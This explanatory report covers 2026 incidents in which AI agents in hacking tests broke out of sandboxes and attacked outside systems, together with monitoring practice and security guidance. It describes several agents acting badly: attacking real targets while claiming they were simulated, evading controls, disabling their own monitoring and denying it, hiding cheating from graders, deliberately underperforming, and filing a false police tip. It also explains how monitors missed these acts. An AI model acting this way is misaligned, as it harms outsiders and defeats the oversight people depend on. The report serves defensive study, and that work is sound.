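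To test for bias, Anthropic showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 each tool result from the PyPI run separately. They judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. Part of this gap is reasonable, because the fresh instances didn't see the original prompt, which stated that there was no internet access. But even while the internal research model was actively testing whether the internet was real, it labelled 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for a separate instance.

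A better test is whether the model would have acted differently if it had known the internet was real. Anthropic took the record of the run up to a chosen point, edited it, and had the model continue from there many times. When Anthropic added clearer signs of a real internet just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of continuations with or without those signs.

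Mythos 5 changed its behaviour only when the evidence was unambiguous. When a tool result included an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet, it never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. An honest mistake about the environment can't fully explain this pattern, because a model that would have stopped if it thought real harm was likely should have become more cautious as evidence that the environment was real grew stronger.

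Reminders about the permitted scope became less effective within a few steps. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder was the last thing in its prompt, 55% when it had taken one more step since, and 40% after three steps. This matters for ordinary agents because a user usually states the limits once, at the start, and the agent may then make hundreds of tool calls, whereas an egress rule applies equally to every call. The rates come from a model already in the middle of an attack, so an agent doing office work may follow its instructions for longer.

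By contrast, Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was real, and it attacked considerably less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its main fault was not checking whether it had permission, which a clear statement of scope might have prevented.

### How newer models behave

Anthropic also recreated the situation as a test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The lower rate is an improvement, but it is still much too high to let these models work unsupervised in a similar setting.

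The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Some of the 30% may therefore be cases in which the model would have stopped if the target had been real. For this reason, Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

UK AISI's own experiments make this explanation less reassuring. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the institute's test. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as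 important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

The two investigations differ on how well telling a model about its situation prevents attacks. Anthropic found that a clear statement about the live internet stopped the original attack. In UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. The results don't contradict each other, because the scenarios and wording differed, but operators shouldn't rely on a warning in the prompt to stop an agent.

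### Training and impossible tasks

Developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and sometimes an agent gets the reward by cheating. OpenAI found that increasingly complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or test code, became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model. The training rewarded this cheating, which may have made the model more likely to do similar things in the hacking tests.

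As a test, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks in which cheating was possible. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Before the training, it did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't show that cheating caused the actual incidents. Anthropic's search for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning found no single root cause.

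Many of the agents also had tasks they couldn't finish. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The message boards that appeared in May began when an agent couldn't reach a file it needed and left a note asking other agents for it. In Anthropic's tests, one model's target had shut down and another model couldn't abort its run.

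Allowing the agent to end an impossible task seems to help a great deal. Anthropic changed the internal research model's instructions to say that it could stop without penalty if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. When Anthropic resumed the run from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, the model gave up within four steps every time. It gave up within ten steps only 40% of the time when resumed after it had begun debating whether the internet was real. The option to stop is therefore most useful if the agent knows about it before it starts looking for alternatives.

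In the printer task, the manager could tell the agent to leave a price blank if it can't find one. This instruction is easy to add and might keep the agent from opening an account with the third supplier, although Anthropic tested the idea on only one model in one situation.

### Failed isolation or misaligned behaviour

Failed isolation better explains how harm reached outsiders in Anthropic's four cases. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended, and this is almost certainly right. The agents didn't have to break out of their environments. Stating which systems were in scope might also have prevented some of the attacks.

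Gaps in isolation explain much less about the other cases. UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and the agents on public websites were allowed to browse. OpenAI's sandbox had controls, but the agents deliberately worked to get around them. The flaws they exploited were real security failures, but a program that only did its task would never have encountered them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better security controls.

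Misaligned behaviour can't harm outsiders unless the agent can reach them. Security failures and misalignment are therefore compatible explanations, and most of the incidents would not have happened without both. OpenAI and Anthropic now acknowledge failures of both kinds. UK AISI also investigated its models' behaviour, but argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

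For an operator, isolation is the more dependable of the two remedies. An operator can check a sandbox before each run, whereas Anthropic did not learn from its pre-release testing that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. But isolation is enough only for agents that can work offline. Agents that browse live websites also need limits on their actions there.

### What the cases say about ordinary use

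Hacking tests are unusual because the developer tells the agent to attack something, rewards persistence, and switches off the safeguards that would normally block an attack. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four cases unlikely in ordinary use, and its replays suggest that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked most of it.

OpenAI tested a model on a version of ExploitGym designed to detect attacks on infrastructure. Adding ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions reduced the model's tendency to attack by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This strongly suggests that the July figures don't apply to ChatGPT. However, OpenAI designed the test after the incident, so it may not predict behaviour in situations that nobody has thought of.

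The less dramatic cases are more relevant to companies that use agents, because they involved ordinary jobs such as collecting statistics and filling in forms. Some of the behaviour in Anthropic's October report came from its employees' everyday use of Claude. None of the published accounts gives the number of comparable tasks that ended without trouble, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. The rate could be very low, since companies run enormous numbers of agents and a few bad cases attract most of the attention. There have probably been more cases than the published ones, because several of these were found only when somebody went looking.

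### Cutting off the internet

By autumn, developers and testers were much less willing to give agents access to the live internet during tests. Anthropic's October decision covers its internal evaluations generally, not only the hacking tests. UK AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests, and it is building network controls to restrict when agents have it. After the July incident, OpenAI at first blocked all outgoing network access for the research workloads that had used the affected sandboxes. It is now reopening some research systems under tighter controls.

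Testing agents on stored copies of websites protects bystanders. For example, a form submitted on a copied police website sends nothing to the police. But copies are less realistic, and the investigations of Mythos 5 show how much realism matters. If models behave differently when they think a website is fake, good behaviour on a copy doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the original.

The cut-off also doesn't protect customers, whose agents will still use live websites. With less live testing beforehand, developers may discover some problems only after release. A reasonable compromise would be to run most tests offline and allow live access only for a few closely watched runs, with a short allowlist and no ability to submit forms or send messages.

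## What monitoring has caught and missed

In the 2026 cases, developers and testers took between three days and about seven months to discover that their agents had acted against outsiders. Some of the agents worked with nobody reviewing their records. At OpenAI, security software raised alerts well before the attack on Hugging Face, but staff underestimated them. Developers have since built monitors that can stop an agent mid-run and would have caught the known attacks. There is much less evidence about how these monitors will handle unfamiliar attacks.

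### Records and readers

A monitor of the printer agent could use its tool calls, its network traffic and its written reasoning. The harness can log each tool call, such as a request to open a supplier's page, and its result. Software at the edge of the sandbox can log which sites the agent contacted and how much data it sent. The written reasoning, often called the chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working out what to do next.

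Suppose the agent opens an account with the third supplier. The network log would show only traffic to an approved site, and the log of tool calls would show a submitted form. The agent's written reasoning might also show that it wanted the price for registered customers and assumed the manager would agree. Reasoning can therefore reveal an intention before the agent acts on it, but Anthropic warns that it is an imperfect guide because models don't always write down everything behind a decision.

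Fixed rules take the least computing time to check these records. For example, a rule can raise an alert whenever an agent contacts an unlisted site. A classifier can score each action for danger. A second language model can compare a long series of actions with the agent's instructions, but this takes more computing time. People are slowest, so they usually see only what software has flagged. At Anthropic, software passes about 50 runs a week to human reviewers, according to a commentator's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

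A live monitor can assess an action using only what has happened so far, and the agent may have to wait for the result. An offline monitor can spend longer on its analysis and include how the run ended, but it runs too late to prevent any harm the agent did. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. When its new live monitor detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

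### Traffic that nobody checks

Running monitors on all traffic is expensive, so developers check only a sample. The table shows how much of its internal traffic Anthropic checked offline as of mid-July.

| Type of traffic | What the monitor received | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning from common agent harnesses | Output only | 100% |
| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
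| Higher-impact tool calls by common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | About 0.02% |

According to the commentator's summary, the hacking incidents behind Anthropic's increased risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If a monitor samples tool calls independently at that rate, it has an 18% chance of receiving at least one of the harmful calls in a run that contains 100 of them. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to nearly all of its internal agent use.

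Gaps in logging, as well as sampling, can cause monitoring to miss agent activity. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Outdated instructions led that agent to start other agents without permission checks, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic learned of these agents only from the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no record to confirm this.

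A single setting can also disable several protections at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month gap in which one setting disabled both the filters and the logging of what they would have flagged. As a result, nobody saw an unusual drop in alerts or a list of suspicious chats. Anthropic had kept transcripts, and it found no evidence of concerning misuse when it later ran a classifier over them. Operators can prepare for this kind of failure by storing raw records separately from alerts.

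### Alerts that people misjudged

OpenAI got its first alert on 27 June, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, when its security software detected unusual scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to a hacking test and found that agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff let the test continue.

The second alert, on 5 July, followed the failure of a service that agents used to install software. Investigators found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the route the agents had used. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, even though the June responders had found it. Tests resumed two days later.

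The third alert, on 19 July, flagged unusual use of internal accounts but did not indicate that Hugging Face was involved. OpenAI made the connection the next day, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation.

A firm rule about what to do after an alert would probably have helped more here than better detection. Stopping the test on 27 June would have caused OpenAI some delay but might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

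People can also dismiss correct alerts, especially when most of the alerts they see are false, as happens when the monitored behaviour is rare. When Anthropic's software flagged flawed training environments, reviewers sometimes classed the flags as false positives, and models trained in those environments for longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

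### Searches of old transcripts

Anthropic found its own hacking incidents by searching records it had not reviewed closely at the time. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic used an AI agent to save time, and the search missed a batch of tests that also had access. Staff found the batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR's investigation. It contained the fourth incident, from January.

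Before Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, the US congressman Casar asked in a letter what the first search covered and whether the company could confirm that there were only three incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi disputes Anthropic's broader argument that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour, pointing out that the company noticed the incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look back. This is a fair criticism of the monitoring Anthropic had at the time, but not of the live monitors it has added since.

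The second search was far larger, covering about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

The four incidents consist of seven runs, so the reviewing model had to find seven transcripts among 9.2 million. If it had wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 10,000, people would have had to review about 920 false alarms.

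This search is good evidence that few similar incidents remain in the records it covered. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of harm, because the first stage would have discarded any transcript where an agent did damage without any sign of internet access. Finding the four known cases again doesn't show how many unknown ones the search would miss. A stronger check would be to hide synthetic incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

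Few other developers could afford a search on the scale of Anthropic's. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A company that monitors little therefore has less to report, which gives regulators a reason to require monitoring as well as disclosure.

### Delays in discovery

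The two quickest discoveries, at UK AISI and OpenAI, began with ordinary security monitoring of network traffic and account activity. Any organisation that runs agents can use these tools, which work whether or not the model writes down its intentions.

Network monitors are less useful when an agent does harm through a normal channel. A form submitted to a police website looks like ordinary web traffic, so a network monitor would probably not have flagged the false murder tip, which went unnoticed for about two months. To catch the tip, a monitor would have had to compare what the agent wrote with the task.

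The people affected by an incident may not hear about it as soon as it is discovered. UK AISI found its agents' unauthorised activity on 28 July, and OpenAI reports that the institute told it on 3 August that an OpenAI model was involved. Six days is not long for a careful investigation, but an agent can make thousands of tool calls in that time. That is a good reason to stop the agents as soon as there is a credible alert, as UK AISI did, and investigate the details afterwards.

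### Replays of known attacks

Anthropic ran its monitors on recordings of the three incidents it had disclosed in July. Its new live monitors, built to detect sandbox escapes, reliably caught the behaviour. The table shows the results for monitors Anthropic had built for other purposes.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers: turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
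| Auto mode: actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor: actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Incident flagged |

The cyber classifiers normally stop customers from using Claude to attack others. Those that ship with Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, because a single flagged turn is enough to end a session. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, before the agents had done anything, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They also flagged many actions from before the agents reached the internet. The classifiers seem to detect hacking in general, whether or not the agent has permission for it. This makes them unusable in hacking tests, so Anthropic leaves them off there. It also suggests they would do little to stop an agent from submitting a false form.

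Auto mode would have stopped two of the three attacks. In limited follow-up tests, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Auto mode mostly failed to stop the internal research model, perhaps because that run looked like a normal exercise and Anthropic had instructed the classifier to allow the intended parts of such exercises.

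The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It consisted of a version of Claude Opus 4.8 instructed to look for sabotage and recklessness, followed by a filter to remove false alarms. Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, and this reasoning led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

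Without the reasoning, however, the monitor would have missed the internal research model's incident. It flagged that incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm the model had done. The tool calls and results alone did not raise an alarm. A developer could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, then investigate whenever either raises an alarm. This would have caught both incidents, but it would also require more computing and produce more false alarms.

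OpenAI ran a similar replay with Auto-review. In preliminary experiments, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run that OpenAI tested. In normal use, however, it checks only actions that need extra permissions. The agents reached the internet through a service they were already allowed to use, so Auto-review might not have checked some of their early steps.

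### Why replays overstate future performance

Anthropic built its new live monitors after the incidents, knowing what the agents had done. The replay was a necessary but easy test, confirming that the monitors work on the problem they were designed for. The next serious incident may not involve a sandbox escape. Auto mode, which Anthropic did not design around these attacks, missed one of the three, and that result is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar cases.

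The sample is also tiny. Even if the three incidents were a random sample of future ones, catching all three would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37% (the lower end of a 95% confidence range). The sample was not random, because a replay can include only incidents already discovered, so attacks that are hard to notice are probably underrepresented.

An agent in a recorded run also can't react to the monitor. In a live run, a blocked agent might give up, try another method or stop writing about its plans. Anthropic let the models continue from some of the blocked steps, which is more realistic than a pure replay, but it ran too few of these tests to measure how often Mythos 5 would eventually get past the monitor.

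Replay results also apply in practice only if the monitor is switched on, receives the whole run and has somebody to act on its alerts. Those conditions were not met in the cases of Anthropic's 0.2% sampling and OpenAI's decision of 27 June. Tests with attacks that a monitor's developers have never seen, like those Apollo Research used on auto mode, are more informative about detection, but they don't measure how staff will respond.

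### How long written reasoning will stay useful

Written reasoning has been one of the best sources of evidence about agents, despite the failure with Mythos 5. OpenAI found that some agents in its hacking tests tried to alter their own records to hide cheating from the automated grader. The agents described these attempts very openly in their reasoning, and none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its monitors use.

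This openness partly depends on how developers train their models. If they penalise a model for writing about a forbidden shortcut, it may learn to stop mentioning the shortcut rather than stop taking it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (13 October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

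A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the training had worked. Google cites this example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic also tries to avoid training on the reasoning, but found in the spring that it had done so by accident in a fraction of its training runs. It has since added technical safeguards to make such accidents less likely.

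Reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. These results mostly come from tests that included instructions to evade monitoring.

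In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra is better behaved. But if the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, some of the difference could be due to Astra writing less about what it was doing. Developers who compare models by flag counts need a second measure that doesn't depend on reasoning, such as the number of forbidden actions in the tool log.

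### Monitors within an agent's reach

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened or disabled safety monitoring during internal coding work and that one had then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring off, and had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026).

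Whatever the cause, the agents had enough access to change how OpenAI monitored them. A monitor that runs outside the agent's environment, under an account the agent can't use, is much harder to disable. Operators can also compare the list of running agents with the list of agents sending records and treat missing records as an alert, rather than rely on an agent's statement that monitoring is on.

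Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable its offline monitoring, but omits the details from the public version of its risk report. Before the July incidents, it let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking the system. The employee found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

### The cost of live blocking

False alarms do more harm when a monitor can stop an agent, because a mistaken block interrupts work that somebody wanted done, while a mistaken flag in an offline review only wastes a reviewer's time. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a task with 500 actions has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. That would be tolerable in auto mode, where the agent can usually try a safer method, but it would be a serious problem for a monitor that ends the whole task, as Anthropic's new one does.

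The response to a monitor's alert should depend on the likely harm. A developer who ends a hacking test after a false alarm loses some computing time, but that loss is small compared with the harm of a possible break-in. An office agent that compares printer prices doesn't need such a sensitive monitor. If the monitor can't clearly classify one of the agent's actions, the harness can pause the agent so the manager can review the action.

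Monitoring also uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra with tools, including by customers, and says this has a "significant compute cost". A small company would spend less if it checked every network connection with fixed rules and used a language model to check only the riskier actions.

The privacy risk is harder to reduce, because an agent's records can contain its user's emails, files and passwords. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers whose requests it has not stored until now. It argues that some attacks can be detected only across many requests, because each request looks harmless on its own. It has seen criminals use stolen accounts to attack the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by examining multiple requests over time.

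Customers with strict confidentiality duties may still object to stored logs, which are also worth stealing. Operators can remove passwords before storage, limit who may read the logs and delete them on a fixed date, but early deletion limits later investigations. A 30-day limit on Anthropic's test records would have erased the records of the January incident long before August, and those of the false police tip before anyone noticed it.

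## Which practices count as standard in guidance and surveys

People call a security practice "standard" when authorities recommend it, when a formal standard or a law requires it, or when most organisations follow it. For AI agents, a practice can meet only one of these tests. Government agencies and developers agree on most of what a company should do, and none of them relies mainly on filters. But most of their advice is voluntary, and there is little good evidence on how many companies follow it.

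### What authorities recommend

The broadest guidance comes from cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States (the Five Eyes intelligence alliance). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies, lists more than 100 recommended practices without ranking them. The Frontier Model Forum published its brief in June. The Forum's members build agents, so they have more reason than the agencies to worry that security controls will make agents less useful.

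In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to use the new term.

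| Practice | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Frontier Model Forum | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Yes, with credentials that expire after the job | Yes | Yes |
| Sandboxing | Yes | Yes | Single-use infrastructure where possible |
| Blocking outgoing traffic by default | No default given; network egress is an example of an action that may need approval | Egress policy, with no default given | Strict allowlist where possible, through a monitored gateway |
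| Approval of consequential actions | Yes | Yes, with a warning about fatigue | No heading |
| Logging | Yes | Where appropriate | Collect and keep evidence |
| Live monitoring | Yes | Monitor for unusual behaviour | Monitor for unexpected activity |
| Agent identity | A separate cryptographic identity for each agent | Open problem | No heading |
| Input filtering | Partial protection | Supplement to other controls | No heading |
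| A way to stop the agent | Interruption during a task | User can redirect the agent or take over | Rapid blocking or termination |

The October document groups its advice under ten headings, and "no heading" means that none of the ten is about that practice.

All three documents recommend limited access, isolation, record-keeping, monitoring and a way to intervene. Conventional security has used these measures for decades, and none of them requires software to recognise hostile text. The Five Eyes agencies advise companies to manage agents within their existing security programmes instead of treating AI security as a separate discipline.

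The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, reached similar conclusions for state and local governments. Its report *Prompt Injections* (2026) warns that these governments face a growing threat because they have adopted generative AI so widely. The announcement, *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk*, recommends least privilege, an inventory of everything the AI tools can access, and human approval before the tools run code or erase data. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* adds regular log reviews.

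OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, organises its December 2025 list for agentic applications by risk, such as an attacker redirecting an agent's goal, so the entries don't correspond exactly to a table of controls. Security teams can use the list to think through what might go wrong before they choose controls. The Five Eyes agencies recommend OWASP's work for this purpose, but warn that its 2025 list for language models may miss some attacks unique to agents.

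### Where the recommendations differ

The clearest difference is over outgoing traffic. The three US agencies want a strict allowlist where possible, while the Five Eyes guidance recommends an allowlist for tools but mentions network egress only as an example of an action that might need human review. For an agent that browses, an allowlist is better than human review because each page visit sends traffic out, and a person asked to approve every connection would soon stop reading the requests, as users of coding agents do.

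The documents also differ on human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want approval before any high-impact action, and want the system's designers or operators to decide which actions need it. An agent that decided this itself could avoid review by classing a payment as routine. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends approval for irreversible actions, but warns that people may click through the requests, which creates "the illusion of oversight". Anthropic's experiment with paid testers supports this warning.

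The Five Eyes agencies are more confident than the developers about how to handle agent identity. They recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic keys, listing it in a trusted registry, and refusing access to any agent that isn't listed. A company could then see which agent opened an account and cancel that agent's access without affecting anyone else. The Forum considers agent identity an open research problem, because existing login systems were designed for predictable software acting for a single person or machine. They are poorly suited to an agent that starts several other agents and works for two employees.

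The largest disagreement is about which jobs to give agents. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", while the Forum tells companies to weigh security against usefulness. Under the agencies' stricter advice, the printer task would be acceptable, but an email assistant with access to a whole inbox probably would not. Many products on sale today, including such email assistants, seem to conflict with this advice.

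### How the guidance ranks filtering

Each document that recommends filters treats them as a supplement to other controls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to add prompt injection filters and analyse the meaning of incoming text, but say only that strong input controls "can partially mitigate" common risks. They also recommend several layers of guardrails, from simple rules to machine learning, and warn against relying on any single mechanism.

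The Frontier Model Forum advises that agent security "should not rely on detection alone". It recommends relying mainly on deterministic limits outside the model, with classifiers to complement them, because firm limits may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness. This concern fits the test results for restrictive designs such as CaMeL, which completed no tasks on the AgentDyn benchmark.

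This agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among government agencies alone. The Forum's members develop classifiers and have a commercial interest in presenting them well, but the Forum still advises against depending on them. However, the documents are not fully independent, because they cite many of the same sources and CISA and the NSA helped write two of the three in the table.

An example from the Five Eyes agencies shows why filtering has only a supporting role. An agent installs security updates on a company's devices and has permission to change files throughout the system. An insider asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the insider has no authority to order this. The request contains no suspicious wording, so a content filter would probably pass it.

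The agencies advise operators to keep agents in environments where the agents can't write to logs, and to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They also recommend that software check permission at every request, because an approval checked only at startup can remain in force after circumstances have changed.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Most of this guidance leaves operators to decide how much access is too much. Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, gives a simple test based on the lethal trifecta. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties:

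- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work unsupervised. A person might approve its actions, for example.

The third property is broader than in Willison's trifecta, because it covers any change the agent can make as well as messages that could carry data out. In the printer task, the agent reads suppliers' pages and edits a spreadsheet, so it has two of the properties. The manager could stay within the rule by giving the agent a folder that contains only the spreadsheet. If the folder also held staff records, the agent would have all three properties and need supervision.

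The rule is popular with practitioners partly because anyone can apply it without measuring how often a model obeys an attacker. Willison otherwise welcomed it, but objected that an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm, for example if it can read untrusted pages and change things. Adding an exception for this combination would make the rule more accurate but more complicated.

The Frontier Model Forum says a ban on combining all three capabilities may be useful for higher-risk work, though it would make agents somewhat less usable. Under such a ban, an email assistant that answers new customers would need supervision for nearly everything it does, so the operator would depend on people reading approval requests carefully.

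Many agents keep notes between sessions, which also makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose an agent reads hostile pages on Monday without access to private data, then handles private files on Tuesday without reading any new pages. Each session appears to follow the rule, but Monday's notes bring untrusted text into Tuesday's work. An operator would have to clear the notes between sessions or treat them as untrusted input.

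Like the trifecta, the rule assumes an attacker, so it is a useful minimum for protection against injection but not a complete policy.

### Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators

The most specific rules resulted from the summer's incidents. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had asked every organisation testing its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic also follows. The practices apply to tests of hacking ability, not to customers using the safeguarded models.

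By default, each test must run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Someone must verify this configuration before every evaluation. The rules do not specify who, but a person who didn't set up the sandbox would be more likely to notice a mistake.

Before a series of runs, evaluators should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it escapes. They should also confirm that the task is possible, since impossible tasks contributed to several of the summer's incidents.

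Every prompt must list the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. Anthropic wants evaluators to phrase these limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction applies however the network is configured, but the claim is false if someone has left the internet connected by mistake, and an agent that believes it may conclude that the real websites it finds are simulated.

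The distinction between what an agent can't do and what it has been told not to do is just as useful in an office. If a manager tells the printer agent that it "can't" open accounts, that may be false. Telling it not to open accounts is clearer. Neither sentence enforces anything, so Anthropic's rules also require a live monitor that receives the stated scope, watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the model goes outside that scope.

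When a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope. This condition is sensible but hard to meet, because a monitor's success on known incidents is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones.

### US practices for agents that act without instruction

The October document from NIST, NSA and CISA applies similar ideas more widely. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say it may also suit companies that deploy such agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used for model tests.

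The agencies define a "control incident" as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. They exclude actions caused by prompt injection, because in those cases an attacker gave the instruction. A control incident need not involve hacking. Their examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders, so the false tip to the Philadelphia police could qualify.

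This definition separates two problems that much of the other guidance treats together. It also helps explain why none of the ten headings covers filtering, since an agent that oversteps by itself has no hostile text for a filter to find. The technical controls mostly concern access and containment. The agencies advise developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations", a more demanding assumption than most office networks are built on.

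They also define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without causing one. Organisations should agree in advance on how to score the severity of incidents and near-misses and how to respond to them. Such an agreement might have led OpenAI's staff to stop their hacking test after the alert of 27 June.

The agencies also recommend setting up a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. This would have helped the owners of the websites that agents used as message boards, who had no obvious person to contact. A further recommendation is to notify affected parties, the government and the public. Fast notification matters most when the victim has not noticed the incident.

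### Formal standards for agents

Several formal standards for general security already cover much of what agents need, and auditors can check an organisation against their text. The Frontier Model Forum considers two of them still relevant to the infrastructure that agents run on: ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. SP 800-53 includes least privilege, audit records and network boundaries that deny traffic by default.

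These standards don't explain how to apply such controls to an agent. An auditor can check whether an employee has more access than their job requires, but an agent's job may change with every request. The Forum suggests that agents might receive each permission only when a step needs it and lose it right after, but lists this as an open research question, partly because many people want agents for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from new emails.

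NIST plans to fill part of this gap with overlays, which select and adapt controls from SP 800-53 for a particular kind of system. It proposes one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. According to NIST's project page, updated on 20 October 2026, only the overlay for predictive AI (systems that make forecasts or classifications) had even an annotated outline. Organisations therefore can't yet certify their agents against these overlays.

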